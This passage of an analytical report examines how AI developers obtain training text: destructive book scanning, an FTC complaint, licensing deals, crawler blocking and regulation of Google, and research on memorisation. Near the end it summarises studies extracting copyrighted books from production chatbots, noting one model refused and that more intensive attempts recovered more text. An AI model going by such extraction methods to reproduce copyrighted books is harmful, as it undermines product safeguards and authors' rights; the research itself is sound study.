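Several sellers told Brown that they screen orders themselves and hold back anything too rare or interesting, though one who cancelled orders "took a massive hit" to the rating that marketplaces use to rank shops. One bookseller was unsure whether to hold back an uncommon work on Chicana anarchism, because refusing the sale might mean that no model ever trained on a book about the subject.

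The companies could quickly settle most of the question of whether they destroyed the last copies of any books by sharing their scanning records. Their scanning crews log the ISBN of every book, and library catalogues list holdings by ISBN. A regulator with both lists could count the destroyed titles that no library holds, then search for copies of those titles in shops and private collections.

### What a rival would have to spend

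A scanning programme shuts out competitors only if they cannot repeat it. p4sc4l, an online digest of the Anthropic exhibits, mentions a vendor's proposal to convert between 500,000 and two million books in about six months. Brown also gives two million as the total for the plan. The cost of copying such a programme can be roughly estimated.

The closest public price for bulk books comes from outside the AI industry. Fox and Fable, a British bookseller and wholesaler, paid about £754,000 for 236,000 books, according to *How AI is driving more customers than social media for one bookshop*. That is £3.20 each, or a little over $4, though used books by the pallet may well be cheaper. At that price, two million books would cost about $8.5 million. A sign in an ARC facility seems to set a target of 200 books a day for each scanner, so scanning two million would take 10,000 operator-days, or $3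 million if an operator costs $300 a day. Suppose that receiving, cutting and checking triple the labour bill to $9 million, and that freight adds $2 a book. The total is then about $21.5 million, or $11 a book. The wage, the multiplier and the freight are assumptions, but the total is consistent with the court record, which shows that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books.

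A latecomer would pay more. If the cheap copies of one title in ten had sold out and the remaining copies of those titles cost $110 each, the average of Brown's four sales, the bill would double to about $43 million. Scanning books without damaging them also costs more. Google's operators reportedly scanned about 1,000 pages an hour. At that rate, two million books of 300 pages would take 600,000 hours, or about $22 million in wages. Brown thinks Anthropic could have spared its books for "a few extra million", which looks too low.

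Time is not much of an obstacle. ARC would need one to four months to scan two million books, depending on which of its figures is correct. It also rents its machines to anyone.

Any leading developer can therefore afford to copy the programme. Anthropic paid about 70 times as much to settle its piracy case. Most universities cannot afford it, nor can young companies without large investors, and they would need to share the cost or find the text elsewhere. The programme also yields a modest amount of text. Two million modern books at 141,000 tokens each hold 282 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of a corpus the size of DeepSeek's.

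### The complaint to the FTC

Demand Progress Education Fund's *AI Industry's "Hoard-and-Destroy" Practice of Bulk Acquiring and Destroying Physical Books* (2026) describes destroying books as the latest of several ways large AI firms corner what their competitors need. The others are hiring away start-up founders, exclusive partnerships with cloud providers, and contracts that give one developer a publisher's archive. The signatories want the FTC to use its power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to compel companies to supply information for a study, and then to judge whether the practice is an unfair method of competition under Section 5. They do not ask the FTC to restrict AI training.

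They argue, correctly, that *Bartz* does not settle the competition question, because fair use is a defense against copyright owners and nobody had asked Alsup about competitors. *Generative AI*, an article in the George Mason Law Review, makes the same point and cites a 2023 comment in which the FTC told the Copyright Office that misuse of copyrighted material could sometimes amount to unfair competition.

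The foreclosure theory succeeds only if the input is essential, its supply is hard to expand, rivals have no other way of getting it, and the accused company gains by keeping it from them. Nicastro replied by disputing nearly all of these points, according to ITIF's summary.

On whether the input is essential, Nicastro says that other training data is abundant. The token counts support him on volume, but they do not show whether a model can learn something from a rare book that it could not learn elsewhere. No one has shown that a developer has fallen behind for lack of a destructive scanning programme, and the signatories offer no example.

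Nicastro's point about reprints and used copies holds for most books, so supply is fixed only for some. The signatories limit their claim to "certain instances" in which reprinting is impractical or impossible. The 1975 checklist that Brown sold is probably such a case, because its publisher would need a reason to reissue it.

Rivals can buy the same books from the same dealers and hire the same scanning firm. At the costs given above, they are not shut out of ordinary ISBN-era books. The claim that they are shut out is stronger for titles no longer for sale, which a competitor can scan only if a library allows it.

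The evidence on incentives suggests that the companies are not trying to deprive competitors of books. A company that wanted to corner the supply of a book would buy every copy it could find, but VGT3 removes duplicates, and managers say they send them back to the dealers. The low cost of conversion and the reasoning in *Bartz* are enough to explain the destruction. The companies do benefit from secrecy, though, and conduct can violate competition law because of its effects even when the motive was ordinary.

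Nicastro also points out that there is no sign of AI companies using their buying power to bid up the price of books, which is a recognized way of hurting competitors. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a buyer who bids up an input breaks the monopoly statute only if it sells its own product at a loss as a result and is likely to recoup that loss later. Nothing like that is visible here. Prices of individual titles may well have risen, because booksellers describe buyers who ignore price, and each time a cheap copy sells, the next one available costs more. However, the signatories give no price data.

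The letter's complaint would be stronger if it addressed the combined effect of many buyers. No single buyer could cut others off from a book with forty surviving copies, but a dozen buyers working through the same ISBN list over several years could remove most of those copies from sale. Companies that scanned early would then have text that a company founded in 2030 lacked. This would disadvantage newcomers as a group without any agreement among the incumbents. Monopoly law handles such cases badly because it usually looks for one dominant firm, though Section 5 of the FTC Act reaches somewhat further. Whether this is happening depends on how many titles have left the market, which the FTC could find out through a Section 6(b) study. Nicastro thinks an investigation would waste the agency's resources. That seems right for a full enforcement case on present evidence, but requesting the ISBN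 logs would take few resources.

The FTC appears not to have publicly answered the letter by early December 2026. It opened an investigation of leading AI firms in September, but *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026) describes this as a matter of accountability and consumer safety and does not mention books. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had earlier said that large content companies' demands for a share of AI revenue felt like "rent-seeking", according to MLex's *US FTC chair warns about 'rent-seeking' by large content companies*. The signatories may have had that attitude in mind when they framed their complaint around rival AI developers and left out authors' rights.

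### The precedent of Google Books

An American court has already considered a deal that would have given Google exclusive control over a large body of books. Google began scanning library collections in 2004, and authors and publishers sued it the following year. In 2008 the parties agreed on a $125 million settlement, which they later revised. It would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books still in copyright unless the owners objected.

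The difficulty was orphan works, books whose copyright owners nobody can identify or find. Because those owners would never come forward to object, Google would have gained a licence to their books by default. A competitor could not have bought the same licence, because there was nobody to sell it. It could have obtained equal terms only by copying millions of books without permission, waiting for a class action and settling it on similar lines. Judge Denny Chin rejected the agreement in March 2011. He objected that it went well beyond the dispute before him, would reward Google for copying without consent, and would give the company a de facto monopoly over unclaimed books. He suggested that the agreement should cover only owners who opted in.

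That settlement would have met the foreclosure test much more easily than Project Panama does, because only one company could hold the legal permission it granted. *Bartz* offers the same defence to any company that buys a book, so Anthropic's competitors can also buy and scan second-hand copies of orphan works.

Chin's decision did not open Google's scans to anyone else. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google could keep scanning and could show short extracts in search results, and most of the books remain visible only in that form. Asterisk's *The Internet promised easy access to every book ever written* calls this a "zombie state" and considers it likely that Google gives its own language models full access to most of the archive. If so, the largest private collection of book text available to any AI developer came from scanning library books without destroying them. At $11 a volume,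 a rival could in theory buy and scan 40 million books for about $440 million, but that price assumes second-hand copies. Many of the volumes Google scanned exist only in libraries, so a competitor would need the librarians' consent and would have to use the slower, non-destructive method.

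## Contracts, crawler access and private platforms

A developer that lacks a text already in digital form usually needs permission to use it rather than a surviving copy. It can buy permission from the owner, collect pages with a crawler that websites agree to admit, or own the platform where people post. Licences mostly raise rivals' costs, crawler access favours Google over everyone else, and platforms give several companies private stores of text and video.

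### What a licence grants

A data licence lets a developer copy a body of text for stated purposes, usually for a limited time, while the owner keeps the copyright. A training licence allows the developer to add the text to its training corpus, while a retrieval licence allows its chatbot to look up an article when a user asks a question and write an answer from it, which regulators call grounding. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, found that many deals cover both uses and that developers often provide cloud credits and technical help as well as cash. The chatbot loses access to the articles as soon as a retrieval licence expires, but models trained under an expired training licence keep whatever they absorbed unless the contract obliges the developer to retire them.

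Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected deals made between 2020 and 2025 from announcements, company filings and press reports, and found five pricing arrangements. Some buyers pay per item. In large deals, they usually pay a fixed fee for access to an archive over a set period. They also pay firms to label or clean data and commission new material from experts. The fifth is the open commons, such as Common Crawl, which is free and so limits what sellers of similar text can charge.

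Of the 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe in detail, these are the main licences for text:

| Owner | Buyer | Material | Reported price | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | Newspapers | Over $250 million for 5 years | Yes |
| New York Times | Amazon | News, recipes, sport | $20–25 million a year | No |
| Le Monde | OpenAI, Perplexity | News | Undisclosed | No |
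| Dotdash Meredith | OpenAI | Magazines | At least $16 million a year | No |
| Reddit | Google | Forum posts | About $60 million a year | No |
| Wiley | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Perplexity | Scientific publications | $23 million | No |
| Taylor & Francis | Microsoft | Journals and textbooks | About $10 million | No |
| HarperCollins | Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | No |
| Chegg | Several | Homework answers | $11 million in half a year | No |

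Only three of the 24 deals count as exclusive, and two of those are investments in whole companies. The third covers News Corp's own titles, so a developer that wants English-language news can go to another publisher, as Amazon did. Radsch, who reviewed the public information separately, calls exclusivity between content owners and AI developers "extraordinarily rare". Most contracts are private, so both reviews could have missed some exclusive ones. But exclusivity is expensive, since a developer would have had to pay more than three buyers combined to be Wiley's only customer.

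Developers scan books because licensing them costs far more. HarperCollins charges about $5,000 a title, which it splits equally with the author, while buying and scanning a second-hand copy costs about $11. Licensing two million titles at the HarperCollins rate would cost $10 billion. A developer that can rely on *Bartz* has little reason to pay that rate, except for books it cannot find in print or rights that a purchased copy does not carry.

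### Whether licences lock rivals out

Radsch argues that licences could restrict access to the best sources, divide developers into those with licensed data and those with legally doubtful data, and lend respectability to companies that had already trained on unlicensed text.

A non-exclusive licence leaves a source open to other developers, but it adds a fixed cost that burdens small companies most. A fee of $60 million a year comes to six cents per user for a service with a billion users, and $60 per user for a service with a million.

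Reddit's data deals show how the two effects can be confused. After its deal with Google, Reddit blocked other search engines' crawlers, so for a while Google was the only search engine that could index the site. But Reddit also sold access to OpenAI and demanded that Microsoft pay. Its posts were closed to companies that would not pay its price, and that price is a barrier to a start-up but not to Microsoft.

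Radsch describes arrangements that have some of the effects of exclusivity even when a contract has no exclusivity clause: access tied to one company's cloud, credits that encourage a publisher to use one developer's tools, and secrecy about terms. Of these, the credits seem the least effective at shutting out rival developers. A newspaper that builds its software on OpenAI's models may find it expensive to switch, but it can still sell its archive to Anthropic. Secrecy matters more for small buyers and sellers, because they cannot find out what a fair price would be.

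Timing gives established developers a firmer advantage. They collected much of their text before owners began to object, and they still have the files. A company founded today has to pay for some of the text they got for free, even if every owner offers everyone the same terms.

Developers are more likely to get exclusive text from commissioned work than from any archive. A developer that pays doctors or lawyers to write new examples can keep the results to itself. Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI developers, had annual revenue of about $450 million in 2025, more than twice the yearly value of all the priced licences in the table. But Mercor works for many developers, so a rival can hire similar people.

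Vincent and colleagues want writers, researchers and other producers to bargain through shared intermediaries, with government assurances that this would not break competition law. They expect collective bargaining to spread power more widely, since individual sellers have so little. It would also raise the price of text for every developer. A flat fee would favour the largest companies, while a fee tied to a developer's revenue would not.

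### Which crawlers websites admit

A website states its rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and the pages each may fetch. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot, Anthropic's is ClaudeBot and Google's main one is Googlebot. Compliance is voluntary, so a site that wants to enforce its rules needs a firewall, software that recognizes a crawler and refuses to send it the page.

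The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, measured the first wave of restrictions on crawling in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Within a year, robots.txt files had restricted more than 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used corpus of web pages, and more than 28 per cent of the text from its most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45 per cent of the corpus. Most of these restrictions were requests that a crawler could ignore.

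Since then, enforcement has become easier. Cloudflare, which carries about 20 per cent of web traffic, began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025 and introduced pay-per-crawl, which lets a site charge a crawler for each page. By early December it had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare*. That number does not measure how much text developers lost, because a crawler may request the same page many times.

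Pay-per-crawl could become expensive if most sites adopted it. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would fill about 19 billion average web pages. A developer that keeps a fifth of the pages it collects would have to fetch about 94 billion to get that many. That would cost $94 million at a tenth of a cent per page and $940 million at one cent. These prices are hypothetical, but a difference of less than a cent per page could decide whether a start-up can afford to crawl the web.

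Sites mostly refuse crawlers that bring them no readers. In July 2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visitor that Anthropic sent back, according to Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap*, so a publisher that blocks it loses almost no visitors. But blocking Googlebot removes a publisher from Google Search, which handles about 90 per cent of searches in Britain. Google also uses the pages Googlebot collects for AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and for AI Mode, a more detailed version. A site could not refuse those uses without risking its search listing.

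In *Google's AI advantage*, Palmieri and Hufnagel reported for Cloudflare in January 2026 that nearly seven times as many Cloudflare customers blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot or Microsoft's Bingbot. They also compared how many different pages each crawler reached in two months. Search Engine Journal and Search Engine Land reported Cloudflare's figures for autumn 2025. The table shows how many pages Googlebot reached for each page another crawler reached.

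| Crawler | Operator | October–November 2025 | Two months to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | – | 5.1 |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | Nearly 200 | 167 |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | – | 714 |

Google's crawling lead over Anthropic shrank by almost two thirds in a couple of months. Cloudflare may have sampled pages differently the second time. If the change is real, it happened too fast to be explained by websites' attitudes, so much of the gap must come from how much each company crawls, which a rival can change by spending more. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers and was lobbying for tighter rules on Google, so it had reasons to stress the gap.

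The figure for Common Crawl is more worrying for small developers and universities, many of which rely on its archive because they cannot crawl the web themselves. Common Crawl is a small non-profit and would fetch far fewer pages than Google even if every site allowed its crawler, CCBot, so money probably explains most of the 714-fold difference. But a site that blocks CCBot also blocks everyone who depends on the archive.

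Google's reach probably gives it little advantage in the volume of training text, since developers already train on much less text than is usable. Sites could also refuse some training before 2026 through Google-Extended, a label in robots.txt that covers Google's AI products outside search, although Palmieri and Hufnagel say customers found that Google's controls did not prevent unwanted uses. Google's advantage is clearer in retrieval, because a chatbot needs access to current pages to answer questions about the news, and publishers are afraid to withdraw Google's access.

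### What regulators have done

Britain has gone furthest. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. This status lets the CMA set rules for Google without first proving that it broke the law. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from training, fine-tuning and grounding, inside and outside search. Google may not rank a site lower in search results for opting out. It must also credit sources clearly and show publishers how users engage with their pages in AI features.

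Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to offer controls for individual pages. The rules protect any publisher whose pages appear in AI answers shown to users in Britain. Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that Google would extend the controls worldwide.

The requirement has large gaps. Google does not have to remove what its models have already learned, and it may still train on an opted-out page if it is in an open dataset. The CMA has not required Google to pay for content. It expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations, but several publishers replied that they could not give up appearing in the AI summaries at the top of the results. If they are right, few will opt out, and Google will keep most of its access.

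Cloudflare and many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Palmieri and Hufnagel argued that a site could then block the AI crawler itself instead of trusting Google to respect a setting. The CMA accepted that separate crawlers might work equally well but rejected them as more costly, because Google would have to crawl much of the web twice and websites would have to serve the extra requests. The publishers replied that Google already runs several crawlers. But according to the CMA, the others do far less crawling than Googlebot, which made about half of all web crawls in May 2025. Google's other crawlers, apart from the one for images, made 4.3 per cent.

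The European Commission is investigating AI Overviews but has not reached a decision. It asked publishers whether Google's opt-out was adequate and whether they would use it, with replies due on 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publisher groups added evidence in October, and Google could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its global revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). In July, the Commission fined Google €460 million over its search services, but that decision did not cover AI Overviews. The same month, it ordered Google to share search data with competitors and open its Android phone system to rival AI services (Euronews, 2026, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*). The order could help a rival build a search engine, but it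 would not make publishers admit the rival's crawler.

Cloudflare may have more immediate influence than either regulator. Its planned default settings from 15 September 2026 would block crawlers used for AI training from pages with advertising. SEO Sherpa's *Cloudflare Adds New Ways to Identify and Manage AI Crawlers* warned that this could catch Googlebot, because Google uses it for both search and AI. This would press Google to separate its crawlers without an order from a regulator, but sites that overlooked the setting could lose their search traffic.

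### Text and video that developers own

Some developers run platforms where people write and upload material, so they do not need a crawler or a licence for that material. Radsch describes companies changing their terms of service to allow AI training, often without telling users directly and usually opting them in by default.

| Developer | Platform | Its own use | What rivals can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
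| Google | YouTube | Trains on videos and their transcripts | Anyone can watch the videos, but Google says training on them breaks its terms |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram | Has trained on public posts; Europeans can opt out | Little, since most posts require a login |
| Microsoft | LinkedIn, GitHub | Has trained on content from both | Public code on GitHub, but little from LinkedIn |
| xAI | X | Has trained its Grok model on posts | Little, since X restricts automated access and bars AI training |

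Radsch compares Microsoft's use of GitHub to a private licence that shuts out rivals. The comparison is more convincing for information about how programmers use the site, which only Microsoft can see, than for public code, which anyone can copy.

YouTube is probably the largest of these stores. Users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or about 263 million hours a year. People speak about 200 tokens a minute, so if a third of that footage contains speech, a year of uploads holds about a trillion tokens, equal to 3 per cent of DeepSeek's corpus. Much of it would be repetitive or of poor quality. The images may be more useful than the speech, especially for models that generate or interpret video. The European Commission's investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos for training, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026).

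Owning a platform does not seem to be necessary for building a leading general-purpose model. OpenAI and Anthropic have their users' chatbot conversations but no platform comparable to YouTube or Facebook, and they still compete with Google at the top of the field. Meta has far more social media text than either company but has not pulled ahead of them.

Radsch mainly argues that the layers reinforce one another, so judging each separately understates the power of a company that has several. Google is the best example because it owns YouTube, pays for Reddit's posts and runs the crawler that websites would lose the most by refusing. Competitors can match parts of this, but none has all of it. That makes Google the developer most likely to gain a lasting advantage from access to text, though this access has not yet kept other companies from matching its models.

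### What a broad portfolio would cost

The licences with known prices give a rough estimate of what a company without those advantages would have to spend. The seven publisher, forum and study-site deals with a total price come to about $204 million a year, counting News Corp's fee as $50 million a year, using the midpoint of the New York Times range and doubling Chegg's half-year figure. Ten thousand books at $5,000 each would add $50 million, bringing the first-year total to about $250 million.

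This figure is rough because it treats Wiley's and Taylor & Francis's payments as yearly and counts what several buyers paid Wiley and Chegg as one buyer's spending. It also leaves out every deal with an undisclosed price. If News Corp's deal is truly exclusive, a second buyer would have to license content from a comparable publisher instead.

There are no comparable public budgets for the three types of developer, so the ones below are assumptions.

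| Developer | Assumed yearly budget | Cost of the portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | $10 billion | 2.5 per cent of budget |
| Well-funded start-up | $300 million | 83 per cent of budget |
| University laboratory | $5 million | 50 times the budget |

The richest firms can afford the frontier budget. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, enough to pay for the portfolio for 57 years. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs more than $100 million. The assumed start-up could afford either up to three such training runs a year or the portfolio and almost nothing else.

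The result does not depend much on the exact budgets. A developer that spends a tenth of its AI budget on licensed text needs a budget of $2.5 billion a year to buy the whole portfolio. Perhaps a dozen companies, mostly in the United States and China, have that much to spend on AI. Even if the university's budget were ten times larger than estimated, the portfolio would still cost five times what the university has.

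Licensing therefore gives a few rich companies an advantage over everyone else, but not over each other. It is less of an obstacle to a start-up that works in a single field. A company building a model for chemists could license one scientific archive for $10 million to $23 million, or less if the publisher offers small customers a lower price, and ignore the newspapers and magazines. Universities have to rely on free data, such as Common Crawl and the public-domain books from Harvard, and they have less of it each time a site blocks Common Crawl's crawler.

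## What a model keeps from a rare text

Training on a rare text helps a developer only if the model's weights retain something from it, and they usually retain very little from a single copy. Models retain more of famous books because a large corpus repeats their wording many times, and researchers have recovered a few of these books almost whole from trained models.

### One book among trillions of tokens

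Suppose a language checklist like the one Brown sold runs to 60,000 tokens. In a corpus the size of DeepSeek's, it would make up about one token in 550 million. Training on the rest of the corpus can erase whatever the model learns from the checklist.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this effect. They resumed the training of OLMo, an open model whose developers had published partly trained versions, and inserted 120 invented passages into the ordinary text. One described a government of Mars. The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases from each passage. That probability jumped whenever the model trained on the passage and fell as training continued, quickly at first and then more slowly.

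Some passages appeared once, some ten times word for word, and some ten times in different words. Identical copies raised the probability more than paraphrases did, but the gain faded faster, and after 2,000 training steps the two groups were about equal. A version of OLMo with 7 billion weights gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion. A model that had already processed 1.5 trillion tokens learned a new fact no better than one that had processed 170 billion.

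Distinctive wording should help a model remember a rare text slightly better, because surprising text changes the model's weights more. Chang and colleagues found that the first exposure to a passage had more effect than later ones. But the gain fades if the text isn't repeated.

Recall of real facts depends on repetition in the same way. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each trivia question, meaning those that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. People who could read the relevant page did best on the rare questions, so those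 questions were not simply harder.

They also trained a smaller model twice, once on all of C4 and once on C4 without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that many documents had covered. On questions with only a few relevant documents, the deletion made little difference because the first model had mostly failed those too. This is close to a direct test of whether exclusive access to a text helps. For a rare fact, a developer that had the document would have ended up with much the same model as a rival that lacked it.

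That model had 4.8 billion weights and went through its corpus once, so a current model would probably retain more. But Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that, through size alone, a model would need around a quadrillion weights to answer questions about rare facts well. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the later research and still describes rare knowledge as something models lose or distort.

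### Why facts need more than one wording

A model can memorise a text it sees many times and still be unable to answer questions about it if the wording never changes. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote each a short biography with six facts, including a birth date, a university and an employer. They trained small models on all the biographies, then on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could predict the biographies almost perfectly but answered 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences in a different order, they answered 96.6 per cent correctly. A model five times larger still failed after seeing each person's single biography 1,350 times.

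When every biography listed the same facts in the same order, the models learned to predict the employer from the facts before it, without linking it to the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training a simple classifier to read the employer from the model's internal values immediately after the name. It succeeded about 2 per cent of the time when the model had seen one biography per person, and nearly always when it had seen five with the facts in different orders. A model trained on single biographies therefore can't recall the employer from a question that mentions only the name.

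A fact in a rare book usually appears in one sentence, worded one way. In the same experiments, when some of the invented people had several biographies, accuracy also rose for the people who had only one. A real corpus contains plenty of varied writing about well-known subjects, so a model may learn more from a single account of an obscure subject than it would if every subject had only one account.

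### Inserting documents on purpose

Developers can increase how much a model retains from rare texts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that simply continuing to train a model on a small set of documents works poorly. It and *SPA* (2026) both use a model to expand the documents into a much larger synthetic corpus for training. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) scaled this up to 700 million synthetic tokens for a model with 8 billion weights, and found that questions and answers written from the documents were much more efficient than rewritten versions of them. *KItCAT* (2026) describes a method that needs less compute: corrupting random tokens in the input so that the model cannot rely on the exact sequence. This worked best when combined with paraphrases.

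These methods become less effective as the collection grows. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) reports that recall of specific facts fell as the pool of documents got larger. Its method of turning documents into varied study material kept improving accuracy up to 4 billion generated words, while simpler paraphrasing stopped helping earlier. Some errors suggest that models partly retained the facts. Asked who had received a particular award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year.

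*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) shows the same difficulty in a full training run. Several ways of rewriting factual documents raised scores in small experiments, but the gains were no longer statistically significant at larger scale. The developers then rewrote a broader collection of factual web pages and found more such pages. Together, these two steps contributed most to the final model's improvement on factual questions.

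Rewriting two million scanned books ten times would produce about 2.8 trillion tokens, a manageable addition to a corpus of 33 trillion. Rewriting them a hundred times would produce 28 trillion, almost as much as the rest of the corpus. A developer would have to choose which rare texts were worth the expense.

### How much could fit

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model's weights can store. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million weights on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them has to come from memorization. The amount stored rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice).

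English is so predictable that a good model needs only about one bit per character to encode it. A modern book of 141,000 tokens has about 600,000 characters, so its exact wording takes about 600,000 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 3.6 trillion bits, or about six million such books.

The corpus's 15 trillion tokens, at four characters each, hold 60 trillion bits, about 17 times the model's capacity. DeepSeek's corpus would need about 37 times that capacity. If a model divided its capacity evenly over the 15 trillion tokens, each book would get about 35,000 bits, or 6 per cent of what is needed to store its wording.

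The 3.6 figure is at the high end. The models in that experiment trained on each string hundreds of times or more, while a rare book may appear once. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit at 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to a different family of small models and measured about 0.8 bits.

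| Source | Bits per weight | Books that a trillion weights could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 6 million |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, citing Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 3.3 million |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, citing Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 1.7 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 1.3 million |

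The figure of one bit per character may be too high. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that web text keeps getting easier to predict as a model sees more of the preceding text, up to at least 10,000 characters. If long passages take half a bit per character, the top row of the table doubles to 12 million books and the 15-trillion-token corpus is about eight times the model's capacity. Scheibner and colleagues also found four to five characters per token, depending on the model and the text. At five characters per token and one bit per character, the corpus is 21 times the model's capacity, so the model cannot hold all of it in either case.

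The estimate leaves out the grammar and general knowledge that make English predictable, which the weights also have to store. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, memorization of specific passages rose until the models reached capacity, then fell as more data led them to rely more on general patterns.

Most uses also don't require storing the exact wording. A birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies is one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits. A reference book with 10,000 facts of that size would need about 160,000 bits to store them, roughly a quarter of what its wording takes. Even so, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a free public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data.

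Models divide their capacity unevenly among texts. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters. At one bit per character and 3.6 bits per weight, storing it would take about 75,000 weights, or a millionth of a 70-billion-weight model. A model that size has room for any particular book, but whether it keeps the book depends mostly on how often the corpus repeats it.

### Which books came out

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. They chose half the books at random. They scored each book by the share of its text that a model could reproduce word for word, in stretches of 50 tokens, with a probability of at least 0.1 per cent. That threshold is demanding because the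 model has to give each successive token a probability of about 87 per cent on average.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and essentially all of *1984*. Researchers generated a nearly exact copy of the Harry Potter book from it. The model had memorized about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist* and 12.5 per cent of *Beloved*, although supplying more context raised the latter figure to nearly 80 per cent. It had memorized less than 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel whose author is suing Meta, and almost nothing of the play *M. Butterfly*. It could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3.

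How much a model memorized depended on both its size and its training. Smaller models generally memorized less, and newer Llama models memorized more than older ones of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized only 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*. As a check, the researchers tested Phi 4, which its developers had not trained on whole copyrighted books. From the book they examined most closely, it reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as verses from the King James Bible.

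The models behind commercial chatbots also retain some books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 13 books from four models in August and September 2025. They got nearly complete texts of four books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet: *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. They recovered 96 per cent of the Harry Potter book from Claude, 77 per cent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 per cent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They got nothing from any of the models for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel, and in most of their attempts on copyrighted books they recovered 10 per cent or less.

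These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and more intensive attempts recovered more text from it, so its 4 per cent partly reflects the product's safeguards, and its weights may contain more of the text. But the researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorized, which made success more likely. Recovering the Harry Potter book from Claude cost about $120, more than buying a copy.

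*Sandman Slim* and *The Duchess War* are commercial novels with readers and reviews online, and even they left almost no recoverable wording. A local history with a print run of a few hundred would have much less written about it. Neither group tested such books, since Books3 consists of e-books, but I expect almost none of their wording would be recoverable unless a developer deliberately repeated the text in training.

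### Testing whether a model trained on a book

A developer may have trained a model on a book even if the text can't be recovered from the model. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used a test that can detect fainter traces. They took 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, which offers some chapters free and keeps the rest behind a paywall. For each paragraph, they gave an OpenAI model the original and three paraphrases and asked it to choose the original. They repeated each question with the options in all 24 orders, so that a preference for option A could not affect the result.

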